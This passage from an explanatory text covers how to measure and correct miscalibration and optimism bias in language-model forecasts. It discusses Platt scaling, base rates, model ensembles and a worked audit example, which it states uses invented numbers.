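*Recalibration* uses a record of past forecasts to adjust new ones. Suppose a model has given 200 events a chance of about 70%, and 120 of them happened. The user would then change its next 70% to 60%. Few users have enough forecasts to do this separately for every probability, so they usually fit a curve. A common choice is *Platt scaling*, which works with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

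new odds = *k* × (old odds)^*a*

The user picks the *a* and *k* that would have worked best on past questions. If *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. If *k* is below 1, they all fall. For example, a forecast of 70% has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.643, the new odds are 1.5, which is 60%. The same correction turns 40% into 30% and 5% into about 3%. Because it scales the odds, it can't push a forecast below zero.

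*AIA Forecaster* reports the effect of this correction on a strong forecasting system from late 2025, built mainly on OpenAI's o3. The researchers found that models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%. They set *a* to 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, and left *k* at 1. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they instead fitted the curve to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, a little over half the gain. A similar adjustment improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, so excessive caution isn't unique to models.

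This recalibration corrects excess caution but doesn't remove a lean toward welcome outcomes, and it can make that lean worse. Suppose a welcome event and an unwelcome one each have an even chance, and a model gives them 55% and 45%. With *a* at 1.73, those forecasts become about 59% and 41%, so the lean grows from 5 points to nearly 9. The overall Brier score could still improve if enough of the model's other forecasts were too cautious.

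A single *k* shifts all forecasts in the same direction, so a value below 1 lowers the probabilities of disasters along with those of successes. That is the right correction for a model that predicts yes too often. Correcting optimism requires one *k* below 1 for welcome events and another above 1 for unwelcome ones, so the user has to label past questions by desirability before fitting the two values.

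Platt scaling also can't improve a model's ability to tell which events are more likely, because it keeps forecasts in the same order as long as *a* is positive. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't was 72.3% both before and after the correction.

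This limit explains why recalibrating Manifold's prices on personal goals improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, with a margin of error that included no improvement at all. Chen and colleagues, who fitted the correction to markets that had resolved before 2025, divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score ≈ miscalibration − separation + unpredictability

Unpredictability depends only on how often the events happen. Separation is how well the prices distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

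| Markets | Miscalibration | Separation | Unpredictability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal goals | 0.004 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.105 |
| Outside events | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.243 | 0.049 |

Even perfect recalibration could remove only the 0.004. Suppose 100 people plan to run a marathon, half will finish, and the market gives each of them a 60% chance. Recalibration changes every price to 50%, which is right on average but doesn't show who will finish. Predicting that requires new information, such as how much each person has trained.

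However, the 1.5% improvement is a poor measure of whether the correction removed the optimism. Removing a constant lean of 4.4 points, the average excess in those prices, would improve a Brier score by only 0.044², or 0.0019, and the score improved by 0.0021. The correction may therefore have removed the whole lean, even though it hardly changed the accuracy. Chen and colleagues would have to report the signed error after recalibration, as well as the Brier score, to show whether it did.

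### Supplying base rates and missing sources

A user who knows how often similar events happen can put the figure in the prompt. This works well when the figure settles the question, as it did in OptimismBench, where every model repeated the stated rate. But the user then has to choose which events count as similar. A startup founder could use the success rate of all startups or only of those with experienced founders, and may prefer the more flattering figure.

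Other details in the prompt can also change a forecast substantially. When Cho and Koshiyama took scenarios that stated no base rate and added one sentence of good news, such as a startup having kept several customers, the estimates rose by 13 to 15 points. One sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. A user who supplies a base rate along with a page of encouraging details should check that the model still gives the rate enough weight.

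Missing sources are worth adding when the model has read a one-sided selection. Adding Chinese news closed the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts for Chinese companies, while adding Ukrainian military sources barely changed forecasts about the war. Search quality also matters. In *AIA Forecaster*, the best search method improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, but the weakest improved it only to 0.1217. A user worried about optimism can compare signed errors with and without the new material.

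One before-and-after comparison isn't enough to show that an article changed a model's forecast, because forecasts vary from run to run. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small model's forecasts differed by 6 points on average between two runs with different random seeds and the same news, so an article that appears to move one forecast by 5 points may have had no effect.

### Combining several forecasts

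As with human crowds, averaging reduces random variation but not a shared lean. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. Combining different models can correct their leans only if those leans differ. Leans of +6, +5 and +4 points average +5, so the combined forecast leans as much as the middle model's. Leans of +6 and −2 would cancel if the second model had three times the weight of the first, but a user has to measure both leans to choose those weights. Combining models with closely matching errors, like the three that gave stock recommendations, cancels little of the error.

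Another model can also review the forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, asking a model to pick the best of ten forecasts barely improved the score, from 0.1199 without review to 0.1191 (lower is better). A reviewer that looked for factual disagreements between the forecasts and searched for evidence to settle them scored 0.1125. But if all ten forecasts rest on the same hopeful assumption, no disagreement prompts the reviewer to check it.

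Combining models can add information, which recalibration can't do. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared the two methods in 16 groups of tests, and the best recalibrated single model matched or beat the best pair in only two groups. Picking the winners after the fact favours whichever method has more candidates, so the advantage of pairs may be smaller for someone who has to choose in advance. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), combining a language model with an outside probability gave a Brier score of 0.0732, compared with 0.0757 for recalibrating the outside probability alone.

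Asking one model for several estimates in the same reply is cheaper, but the estimates aren't independent, and the method isn't a reliable substitute. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that asking the model to attach weights to its estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems with a known correct probability.

### A worked audit

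The numbers in this example are invented. An agency that funds construction projects asks a model for the chances of welcome events, such as a bridge opening on schedule, and unwelcome ones, such as a contractor going over budget. The agency wants to know whether the forecasts are too hopeful.

**Measuring the errors.** The agency uses the earlier procedure to compare forecasts with outcomes. It collects 1,000 welcome and 1,000 unwelcome events that its own engineers had given a probability between 30% and 70%. Half of the events in each group happened. The model's forecasts average 57% for the welcome events and 47% for the unwelcome ones, so its signed errors are +7 and −3 points.

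With a standard deviation of 45 points per question, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 2, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The model's bias toward yes is half the sum of the two errors, or +2 points, and its bias toward good outcomes is half their difference, or +5 points.

**Choosing a remedy.** A desirability-reversal test changes the forecasts by only 1 point, so removing hopeful language from the prompt wouldn't help much. Asking each question both ways would remove the 2-point part of the error but leave the 5-point part. Adding inspection reports to a sample of questions makes no clear difference, and a second model has nearly the same lean. The agency therefore subtracts 7 points from forecasts of welcome events and adds 3 to forecasts of unwelcome ones. These fixed adjustments are safe because few of the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If many were, the agency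 would adjust the odds instead.

**Checking on fresh questions.** The agency fixes the correction in advance and waits for another 2,000 events of the same kind.

| Questions | Error on welcome events | Error on unwelcome events | Lean toward good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, uncorrected | +7 | −3 | +5 |
| Second set, uncorrected | +4 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Second set, first correction | −3 | +2 | −2.5 |
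| Third set, revised correction | +0.5 | −1 | +0.75 |

On the second set, the corrected forecasts are too low for welcome events and too high for unwelcome ones. These errors are the reverse of the original ones, so the correction went too far and made the forecasts too pessimistic. The gap between the two errors is now 5 points in the opposite direction, 2.5 times its standard error. The Brier score would not have revealed this, because it improves by 0.0002 even though the lean is as large as before.

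The model's lean may really have shrunk between the two sets, but the drop from 5 points to 2.5 could also be chance. The agency pools both sets, which gives average errors of +5.5 and −2, and revises the correction to match. Since the agency has now used the second set to choose the correction, it needs a third set to test the revised version.

On that third set the remaining lean is 0.75 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The agency can start using the corrected forecasts for projects like these. It will need to repeat the audit when the provider updates the model, because the correction was fitted to the old version's errors.
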